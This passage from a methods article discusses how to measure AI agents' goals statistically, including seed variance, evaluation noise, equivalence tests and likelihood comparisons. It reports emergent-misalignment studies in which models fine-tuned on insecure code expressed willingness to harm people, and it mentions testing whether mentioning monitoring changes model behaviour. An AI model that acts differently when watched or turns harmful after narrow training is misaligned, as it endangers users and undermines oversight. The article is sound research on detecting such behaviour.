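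An agent's classification can also depend on when training stops. The same paper tested DQN-based agents that could see their last four observations. By the end of training, 68% of them reached the second phase in most episodes. But over the last 20 checkpoints, 39 of the 50 agents fell at least once from a success rate of 90% or more to 20% or less. The paper smooths each agent's results over time before counting, which makes that share more stable. An experimenter who plans to test only the final version of each agent should at least check a few earlier ones.

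### Rare behaviors

If one agent in 500 behaves in a certain way, the chance of seeing no such agent in n runs is 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 1,497 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a behavior is rarer than one in 500 takes the same number of runs, provided none of the agents shows it. When no agent shows the behavior, the upper limit on its frequency is approximately 3/n, so 300 runs without a case put the limit at about 1%. The experiment with 512 maze agents had only about a 64% chance of including at least one agent of any particular one-in-500 type.

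Whether 1,500 runs are feasible depends almost entirely on the environment. The original maze experiment took 30 GPU hours per run, so 1,500 runs would take about 45,000 GPU hours. The simplified mazes take 40 minutes per run, which would reduce the total to 1,000 GPU hours. On one task in *CRAX*, a full training run takes 13 minutes on a single high-end processor, so 1,500 runs would take about two weeks.

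With this many agents, noisy testing becomes a problem again. Suppose an ordinary agent takes the coin by accident in 12% of episodes, and the experimenter labels an agent a coin seeker if it takes the coin in at least five of ten. An ordinary agent would pass this test by chance about 0.4% of the time, which gives five or six false coin seekers among 1,500 agents, compared with three real ones if the true share is one in 500. The experimenter can solve this by retesting only the eight or nine agents that passed. Playing 1,000 more episodes with each would distinguish real coin seekers from false ones almost perfectly, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the 1,500.

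## What can be concluded when only one trained agent exists?

The sample sizes above are useful only if the experimenter can train the agent again. Developers usually train a large language model once because training takes so much compute. With only one trained model, the between-seed variance can't be estimated, because the sample variance formula divides by n − 1, which is zero. More test episodes don't fix this, but they can support a claim about that one model. This is often the claim people care about, since every user gets the same weights.

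### Scenarios as the sample

When the agent is a language model, scenarios take the place of game levels. A scenario might be a company inbox that the model has to manage, and the test conditions might be instructions that do or don't mention monitoring. If the claim covers scenarios beyond those tested, scenarios are a random factor.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works this out for tests made of questions, treating the questions as draws from a large unseen population. The formula is the earlier one for agents and episodes, with N questions replacing the agents and K answers to each question replacing the episodes. The variance of the average score is (σ_x² + σ_e²/K)/N, where σ_x² is the variance of the true success rate across questions and σ_e² is the variance among repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. When comparing two conditions, the same formula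 applies to each scenario's difference in score between them.

In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions (σ_x²) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (σ_e²) is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with one answer per question, 4.1 with two, and 2.9 with unlimited answers. With 200 questions and one answer each, it would be 3.5. Treating 50 answers to each of the 100 questions as 5,000 independent answers would give 0.7 points, about a quarter of the correct standard error.

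Scenarios often come in families, such as variations on one story. A reading test that Miller analyzed has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The usual correction for this grouping is unreliable when there are few families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 families as the standard minimum.

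Mixed-effects models can handle this structure too. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical reports about themselves, had eight models each discuss the same 100 topics and treated topic as a random factor. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends random effects for each family of questions and for each question within it, but includes only random intercepts. If mentioning monitoring affects behavior only in office scenarios, the analysis also needs a random slope for families, for the same reason it needed one for agents earlier.

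It is still unclear which population the scenarios represent. If an experimenter writes a few stories and has a language model produce variations, the results apply at best to stories of that kind, and a deployed model may face quite different ones.

### Repeating the test on the same model

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a coding agent's score changes when it repeats the same 500 programming tasks. They combined three language models with two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, or piece of text). Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, making 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

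Researchers in this field call each pass through the tasks a "run", but nobody retrained a model between passes, so the whole spread in scores is evaluation noise. The gap between the best and worst pass tends to grow with the number of passes, so the standard deviation, which has a median of 1.5 points, is a more useful measure. At that level, two single passes by the same agent differ by more than 4 points about 5% of the time, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from one pass each is weak evidence. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

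Those numbers apply to the same 500 tasks. One combination averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, which implies that about half the variance of a single attempt comes from differences between tasks. As an estimate for new tasks of the same kind, that average has a standard error of 2.1 points after one pass and 1.6 after ten, and more passes over the same tasks can't bring it below 1.5.

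Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, didn't remove the noise. Two attempts at one task matched for 93 tokens and then diverged: in one, the agent searched a single file and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded. The setting can also change the agent being measured. One combination's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get a more precise score.

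The amount of noise varies between tests, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating it separately for each one. In *SWE-agent* (2024), the agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each of six passes but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so its overall score was steady even though the tasks it solved changed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, an agent earned 19 of 28 points on one attempt at a task and none on another. A single transcript of a model misbehaving therefore shows that it can misbehave in that scenario, but gives little information about how often it would.

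Scores on small tests vary even more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each, where the seed controlled only the sampling of answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on a mathematics test of 30 questions. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation from chance can't exceed 9.1 points with 30 independent answers. Their later results on that test, from ten seeds per model, mostly have standard deviations of 3 to 9 points.

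The paper recommends at least ten seeds for tests this small. Evaluated this way, most variants of one small base model that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning were not significantly better than the base. DeepScaleR was an exception, scoring 37.0% against the base model's 28.7%. But ten evaluation seeds only establish that this released model is better, not that its training procedure reliably produces better models.

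### Checkpoints of one run

The many checkpoints that developers save during training can't be counted as extra agents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides data that show why. The study covered small language models at five sizes, with ten training seeds per size, and compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

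Models from different seeds settled at a κ of about 0.5, which corresponds to giving the same answer to about 62% of questions if four answers are chosen equally often. But a model's agreement with its own final version kept rising until the end of training. The last few checkpoints of one run are therefore much more alike than separate runs, so the spread between those checkpoints would badly understate the between-seed variance.

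Repeated answers from one checkpoint are even less informative about variation between training seeds, since they come from identical weights. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly notes that an intraclass correlation computed from repeated answers reflects randomness in one model's responses to one prompt, whereas in a study of people it would reflect a population of different individuals.

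### Fine-tuning the same model again

Language models learn to predict text in a long first stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a much shorter round of training, which is practical to repeat even for large models. As with the pretrained robot policies, the fine-tuning seed affects things like the order of the examples but not the starting weights.

Repeating the training with different seeds matters for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behavior. In the original 2025 demonstration, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this effect in 12 open models, using two fine-tuning seeds. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then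 completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They call the effect consistent if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy with both seeds, which happened in only two of the 12 models.

| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | consistent |
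| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | no effect |

Six more models are not in the table. Five showed no significant effect with either seed, and the sixth had results for only one seed, so it couldn't have qualified as consistent.

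The three "inconsistent" models don't show that the seed decided whether a model became misaligned. All three have positive gaps with both seeds, and the p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply that its two gaps are only about 0.7 standard errors apart. If the seed made no difference and each comparison had a 60% chance of reaching significance, 36% of models would count as consistent and 48% as inconsistent through evaluation noise alone.

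Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a better candidate for a real seed effect, although its classification is "no effect". Its gaps have opposite signs and are about 2.8 standard errors apart. One such case among 11 models is only suggestive.

Two seeds also can't establish that an effect is common. If both show the effect, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of seeds that would show it still extends down to 16%. The seed may also affect when misalignment appears. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early to avoid misalignment, but a stopping point chosen with the first seed would have been too late for the second.

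In other cases a few seeds are enough. In *RE-0*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model that writes control programs for simulated robots, using three seeds for each of five tasks, and tested each version on 50 new situations.

| Task | Successes before fine-tuning | Successes after fine-tuning, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Restacking cubes | 4 | 31, 44, 36 |
| Wiping up a spill | 34 | 50, 33, 33 |
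| Lifting with two arms | 2 | 38, 33, 35 |
| Assembling a nut | 2 | 44, 40, 43 |
| Opening a door | 48 | 50, 50, 50 |

On restacking, lifting and assembly, the improvement is far larger than the differences between seeds. On the spill task, one seed produced a perfect score and the other two left the model's success rate roughly unchanged. Evaluation noise doesn't explain this gap, since a model that succeeds two-thirds of the time would almost never succeed 50 times in a row. The main results list the perfect score and give the other seeds in a note, so a reader who skips the note would think the method had solved the task.

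Fine-tuned copies may also share quirks of the pretrained model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmlessness of models' answers before and after narrow fine-tuning. On 320 questions, the scores of six of the seven fine-tuned models correlated significantly with the pretrained model's, and the correlation averaged 0.30 across all seven. This correlation could also arise if some questions invite worse answers from any model. Either way, even a hundred fine-tuning seeds would average out only the randomness of fine-tuning, because every copy would still share whatever the one pretrained model contributes.

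### Repeating the pretraining

Measuring that contribution requires pretraining the model again. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, did this 25 times for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, at about 1,700 processor-hours per run. They wanted to separate findings about one model, which they call an artifact, from findings about the procedure that produced it.

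In one experiment, models pretrained with different seeds had to identify which person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. The experimenters also measured gender bias, as the correlation between a model's tendency to link occupations with men or women and the actual proportions of men and women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or a strong one, and could not have told from the model's accuracy that the result depended on the seed.

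Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of using pronoun-swapped sentences to reduce the bias. Training from scratch on these sentences gave a correlation 0.064 lower than adding them at the end of training. The p-value for this difference was 0.132 when they resampled both the seeds and the 60 occupations in the test, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds. An experimenter with one model per method can resample only the occupations, so the result would look more certain than it is.

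Seeds also affected bias scores in *PolyPythias*, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores do. Unreliable tests may also partly explain the BERT results, since a model's bias on 60 occupations may not match its bias on other occupations.

### Retraining smaller models instead

If the large model is too expensive to retrain, an experimenter can retrain a smaller one many times with the same method. This can reveal which measurements depend heavily on the seed. If small models from different seeds respond in opposite ways to a change in test condition, it would be rash to assume that the large model's response is typical of its training procedure.

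But agreement among small models is weak evidence that large ones would agree. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, became unstable and ended with unusually low accuracy, while none of the 40 smaller runs did. If instability were equally likely at every size, both cases would fall in the largest group less than 4% of the time. Patterns learned from the smaller models helped identify the two unstable runs, but only with data covering most of the large models' training, so they couldn't have replaced the large runs.

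Some behaviors may not appear in small models. Emergent misalignment was consistent only in models with at least 235 billion parameters, so a study that retrained an 8-billion-parameter model a hundred times might have found nothing to measure. Size doesn't fully explain this, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base fell short of that consistency with one seed despite having 671 billion parameters.

Testing many different large models is another option, but they differ in data, design and developer as well as seed, so the variation between them can't be used to estimate between-seed variance. That variation is relevant to claims about language models in general, where each model counts as one observation. *GYROval* warns that with only 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8 to 12% of the time.

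The variation between retrained small models can serve as an assumption for testing a conclusion about the large model. Suppose the large model has an average contrast of 30 points, with a standard error of 3 points across scenarios, and the small models' contrasts have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the large model's contrast varies between seeds by the same amount and is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its training procedure's average runs from about 10 to 50 points. The interval would include zero only if the standard deviation between seeds exceeded 15 points. The experimenter can report that threshold, but can't learn whether the large model's standard deviation exceeds it without training the model again.

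## When does a difference between conditions support a claim about a goal?

Training a model again would show whether a difference between conditions recurs, but not why it occurs. Suppose 100 agents from 100 training runs all take a visible coin more often than an invisible one. Seeing the coin changes what these agents do, and they may be pursuing it. Alternatively, because the coin always stood at the end of a level in training, seeing it might just trigger the jump that used to finish the level, and jumping might bring the agents into contact with more coins.

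A reliable difference between conditions is therefore necessary to claim that agents trained this way seek the coin, but it isn't sufficient. Claiming that they ignore the coin requires evidence that any difference is small, and even that wouldn't show what they pursue instead.

### What each goal predicts

Before testing, an experimenter can write down what each candidate goal predicts in each test condition. For CoinRun, the list might look like this.

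| Test condition | "Get the coin" | "Go to the right" | "Go to the wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible coin in a random place | takes nearly every coin it can reach | takes coins only by accident | takes coins only by accident |
| Invisible coin in a random place | no clear prediction | takes coins only by accident | takes coins only by accident |
| Permeable end wall, no coin | no clear prediction | passes through the wall | stops at the wall |

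The rate at which agents collect the coin can't distinguish "go to the right" from "go to the wall", however many agents the experimenter trains. Langosco and colleagues learned more from the permeable wall, which separates the two goals, than they would have from another thousand episodes with a moved coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit. Similarly, a coin seeker that can't see a coin may wander and hit more invisible coins than if it ran straight to the right. The difference between conditions would then understate how strongly it seeks visible coins. The experimenter can check for this by comparing how long the agent takes to finish levels in each condition.

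Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single levels. They call the unintended candidate goal the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way to pursue the proxy goal is also a best way to pursue the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so an agent's behavior there can't show which goal it pursues. Moving the cheese usually separates the goals, but in about 7% of their randomly generated levels, walls cut the moved cheese off from the mouse, so even a perfect cheese seeker would fail.

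### A floor and a ceiling for the coin rate

Because of such levels, a raw rate has to be compared with a ceiling as well as a floor. The floor, b, is the rate of accidental contact, measured with the invisible coin. The ceiling, c, is the rate for an agent that pursues the coin in every episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take their ceiling from agents trained only on levels with randomly placed cheese.

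If an agent pursues the coin in a share q of its episodes and otherwise hits it by accident, its coin rate is p = qc + (1 − q)b. Solving for q gives

q = (p − b)/(c − b)

The one coin seeker among the five invented agents had a coin rate of 0.85 with the coin visible and 0.10 with it invisible. If agents trained with randomly placed coins reach 0.90, then q = (0.85 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 94%. This assumes that the coin seeker is as skilled as those agents. If it dies more often than they do, its low coin rate will look like a lack of interest in the coin.

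### Ordinary levels and the proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues check directly for lost skill. They compare two ways of training agents in mazes. Standard training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The other adds an adversary, a second program that picks levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps picking such levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

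Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended and proxy goals call for different behavior on only a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε, training that can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return can stop at this agent. But if training brings the agent's regret below ε even on its worst levels, the agent is within ε of the best return on any mix of levels, including one where the goals always differ.

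In practice the adversary helped, but not always. When 1% of training levels had the cheese away from the corner, standard training led to low returns on such levels, while every version of the adversary led to high returns. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly.

A low return can mean that an agent has the wrong goal or that it has lost a skill, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two further checks, each on 256 levels. They first measured returns on non-distinguishing levels, which were high for every training method in both cheese mazes. Then they scored the agents on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, for example giving a point for reaching the corner. The proxy return was high where the true return was low. The agents could evidently still navigate, and they went where an agent pursuing the proxy goal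 would go.

The second check is more convincing in some games than in others. In the maze where a dish replaces the corner, play stops as soon as the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese, so each episode forces a choice. In the corner maze, play continues after the mouse visits the corner, so an agent that explored the whole maze could earn both rewards. In the game with keys and chests, the experimenters found no clean proxy reward, so they instead counted the keys agents were carrying.

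Neither check shows that the agents could have reached the cheese if they had pursued it. Shah and colleagues consider an agent capable of a task if a little extra training brings out the ability faster than training from scratch would. Testing this would require briefly training a corner-seeking agent on levels with moved cheese and comparing how quickly it learns with an agent starting from scratch. If it doesn't learn faster, it may never have learned to recognize cheese away from the corner.

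The difference also has to hold across training runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds in the corner maze and three in a longer training experiment in the dish maze, but the captions of their main plots give the number only as "N seeds".

Even if the preference for the dish were perfectly repeatable, a claim about it would need careful wording. The agents receive each maze as a stack of grids, and the experimenters deliberately gave the dish six grids and the cheese one. When the dish had only one grid, even agents given standard training were fairly resistant to the error. The preference depends heavily on how prominent the dish is in the agent's input, so there is little reason to expect it in a game that displays both objects equally.

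### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

More seeds can't fix a comparison in which two things change at once. Reveron-Fonseca found that agents with memory succeeded 25.1 percentage points more often than agents without it, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 29.5 points. The agents with memory did better for 29 of 30 seeds and tied for the other. The difference is very reliable, but that doesn't by itself show that remembering what they have seen helps agents find the ball.

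But the network with memory also had 3.9 times as many weights, and it could count steps. Play stops after 32 steps, and the reward for picking up the ball shrinks with each one. An agent that can't tell whether it is early or late in play has to average over both cases when it estimates future reward.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained new agents with new seeds, changing one feature at a time, and tested them on 64 levels that no agent had seen.

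| Agent | Seeds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 20 | 95.0% |
| Without memory, equal size, given the time step | 20 | 91.7% |
| Without memory, equal size | 10 | 65.1% |
| Without memory, small | 10 | 61.9% |
| Without memory, small, given the time step | 10 | 90.7% |
| Memory erased at every step | 20 | 67.0% |
| Memory erased at every step, given the time step | 10 | 91.5% |

The agent with memory had an advantage of 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0) over an agent of equal size that had access to the time. The plan, written before any of these runs, required an advantage of at least 15 points, so the result didn't support the claim about memory.

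The drop from 25.1 to 3.3 isn't an exact comparison, because the new agents trained longer and played different levels. On the ten seeds that all the main versions shared, the gap between the original two kinds of agent was 34 points. Size accounted for 9% of that gap, the time step for 78%, and whatever else memory provides for 13%.

With 30 seeds, the standard error of the original gap was about 2.2 points. With 3,000 seeds it would have been about 0.2, but the gap would still have been around 25 points. Memory, size and knowledge of the time differed together in every pair of agents, so only a new kind of agent could separate their effects.

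Erasing the agents' memory at every step reduced success by 28 points, with a drop for all 20 seeds. That drop shows the agents depended on their memory, but not what they used it for. Giving them the current time restored 24 of those points, so they were using memory mostly to keep track of time. Similarly, if hiding a coin changes an agent's behavior, the agent was using the sight of the coin for something, but the change alone doesn't show what.

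Reveron-Fonseca added several of these versions after seeing earlier results, including both that combine the time step with a small or erased network, and labels them exploratory. But their results agree closely with the planned comparison. It is still unclear whether the last few points come from remembering the maze or from tracking time more accurately.

Sometimes the rival explanation concerns the training rather than the test. In 2022, Shah and colleagues discussed InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store even though its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned the goal "be informative" from harmless questions and carried it over to harmful ones. But the developers had told their raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such answers, in which case this isn't goal misgeneralization.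 Both explanations predict the same answers, so asking the model more questions can't distinguish them, but records of how the raters scored harmful answers could.

### When no difference appears

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that agents ignore a feature. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. The equivalence test described earlier therefore depends on a sensible margin. The paper's example is back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimeter line. They begin to say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their rating changes by 9 millimeters.

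For a coin, the formula for q gives a similar reference point. With a floor of 0.12 and a ceiling of 0.90, a contrast of 0.05 means the agent pursues the coin in about 6% of episodes. An experimenter who considers this negligible can set the margin, Δ, at 0.05.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends the two one-sided tests that the 90% interval summarizes. For n agents whose contrasts have mean d̄ and standard deviation s, it works like this:

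1. To test whether the true average is above −Δ, calculate t₁ = (d̄ + Δ)/(s/√n).
2. To test whether it is below Δ, calculate t₂ = (d̄ − Δ)/(s/√n).
3. Call the contrast negligible only if t₁ is above the one-sided 5% critical value and t₂ is below minus that value.

Here are two invented studies with a margin of 0.05.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 10 |
| Mean contrast | 0.01 | 0.02 |
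| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval | −0.009 to 0.029 | −0.052 to 0.092 |
| t₁ and t₂ | 6.7 and −4.5 | 2.2 and −0.9 |
| Critical value | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| 90% interval | −0.005 to 0.025 | −0.038 to 0.078 |

Both 95% intervals include zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference in either study. The first study passes the equivalence test. The second is inconclusive, because t₂ isn't below −1.83 and the average contrast could well be larger than 0.05. The second study therefore supports neither the claim that agents seek the coin nor the claim that they ignore it.

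If the true contrast is zero, showing equivalence with 80% power takes about 8.6s²/Δ² agents. The second study would have needed about 35. If the standard deviation were 0.30, as could happen if one agent in five sought the coin strongly, it would have needed more than 300.

A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. Reveron-Fonseca's interval of 0.9 to 6.0 points excludes zero but lies well within 15 points of it. Memory probably helps a little, but much less than the plan required.

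These tests concern averages, which can hide differences between agents. For the five invented agents, the equivalence test on the average contrast was inconclusive. But each agent played 1,000 levels per condition, so the 90% interval for its own contrast extends only about 0.025 either way. For four of the agents, that interval lies within the margin of 0.05, so the data show quite clearly that four agents ignore the coin and one doesn't. Conversely, if one agent in 20 has a contrast of 0.75 and the rest have none, the average is 0.0375. A study with thousands of agents would correctly find that average negligible, even though 5% of the agents sought the coin.

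### Comparing two goals by likelihood

A likelihood ratio compares two candidate goals by dividing the probability of the observed behavior under one goal by its probability under the other. By Bayes' rule, the experimenter's odds between the two goals after seeing the behavior equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose "get the coin" predicts a coin rate of 0.90 and "go to the right" predicts 0.12. Each coin taken then multiplies the odds in favor of "get the coin" by 0.90/0.12 = 7.5, and each coin missed multiplies them by 0.10/0.88 = 0.114. If the agent takes k coins in m levels, the ratio is

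LR = 7.5ᵏ × 0.114^(m − k)

The likelihood ratio is about 130,000 to 1 in favor of "get the coin" if an agent takes eight coins in ten levels, and about 42 million to 1 against it if the agent takes only one. Real evidence is weaker because nobody knows exactly how often an agent would take the coin under each hypothesis.

Neither goal explains an agent that takes five of ten coins, since each would produce exactly five in fewer than one test in 200. The likelihood ratio is still 0.45, which can look like a near tie between two reasonable explanations, because it compares only the candidates included. These should therefore include at least one without a goal, as in the calculation by Langosco and colleagues.

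The predicted rates for each goal should come from agents that have that goal, including the mistakes they make. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns one policy per candidate goal from demonstrations, including flawed ones, and scores new behavior under each policy. When the agent had systematic biases, its F₁ score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was more than 0.5 higher than that of methods that assume optimal behavior. In CoinRun, an experimenter who assumes that coin seekers never die would conclude that a clumsy one has some other goal.

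The same calculation works for whole routes instead of coin counts, but it requires a sum over all possible routes. In a common model, the probability that an agent with goal g takes route τ is e^(r_g(τ))/Z_g, where r_g(τ) is the reward for the route under that goal and Z_g is the sum of e^(r_g) over all possible routes. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) stresses the importance of Z_g, which is hard to compute in large environments. For example, suppose there are four possible routes and only one leads to a gem. Under the goal "reach the gem", that route earns 2 and the others 0. Under the goal "end up anywhere", all four earn 2. If the agent takes the gem route, both goals give it a reward of 2, so they would tie without Z_g. Dividing by Z_g gives the route a probability of 0.71 under the first goal and 0.25 under the second, which rewards all four routes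 equally.

### One goal for all agents, or a mixture

An experimenter with several agents has to decide whether they all share one goal. Suppose the five invented agents play ten levels each and take 1, 2, 1, 8 and 1 coins. If we assume all five have the same goal, the product of their likelihood ratios favors "go to the right" by more than 10²³ to 1. Yet the fourth agent's results favor "get the coin" by 130,000 to 1.

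A mixture lets each agent have either goal. If a share w of all agents from this training procedure seek the coin, the probability of the results is

L(w) = Π_i [w · P(kᵢ | get the coin) + (1 − w) · P(kᵢ | go to the right)]

where kᵢ is the number of coins that agent i took. Here, L(w) is very nearly proportional to w(1 − w)⁴, which is largest at w = 0.2. With that value, the mixture makes these results about 280 times as probable as a single coin rate of 0.26 for every agent.

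Extra episodes would make each agent's goal clearer, but the estimate of w would still rest on a count of one agent in five.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A skeptic could accept all these numbers and still object that "the agent pursues the coin" is just a loose way of saying "the agent takes the coin in 85% of levels". Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a high score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that wants cheese wants this piece or any piece, now or later, and how an observer could tell. In another of their examples, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. Every move then serves the goal of reaching the black hole, so whether the mouse counts as pursuing that goal depends on how the observer sets up the model.

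Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring that a model represent its goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. They also accept that several goals can fit the same behavior.

The usual reply is that describing an agent by its goals predicts what it will do in untested conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces this view to philosophers such as Davidson, Lewis and Dennett. For example, "pursues the coin" implies that the agent will try to reach a coin on a high ledge behind a moving saw, while "takes the coin in 85% of levels" implies nothing about that level.

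Brown and Young provide some of the best evidence that such predictions can work. They gave each of 108 maze agents one score per object, and modeled the chance that it reaches object A before object B as

P(A before B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is one point above B's, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B's score is also one point above C's, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only seen one object at a time.

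Using one seed per training sequence is not a problem for this result, since the claim is about how consistently each agent chooses. But the agents had already encountered the objects in the held-back pairs as part of other pairs, in the same kind of maze. An agent with a simple reflex to move toward crosses could score just as consistently. Distinguishing a reflex from a goal requires conditions that differ more, such as a maze where the agent must first move away from the cross to reach it.

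Any set of conditions can establish only so much about an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two reasons an experiment may fail to separate goals. Some goals always produce the same behavior, such as a reward of 1 per coin and a reward of 2 per coin, and no experiment can or needs to separate them. Others produce different behavior, but only in situations the experimenter hasn't tried. In principle, an observer who can design any environment can identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Agents that mistake lines for walls don't meet these assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behavior only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world, so two agents that have acted identically so far may respond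 differently when the environment changes.

A claim about a goal is clearest when it names the alternatives that the tests ruled out. For the original CoinRun agent, the evidence supports the claim that it goes to the right, and not to the wall or the coin. The tests don't show whether the agent would still go right if the end of the level were on the left.
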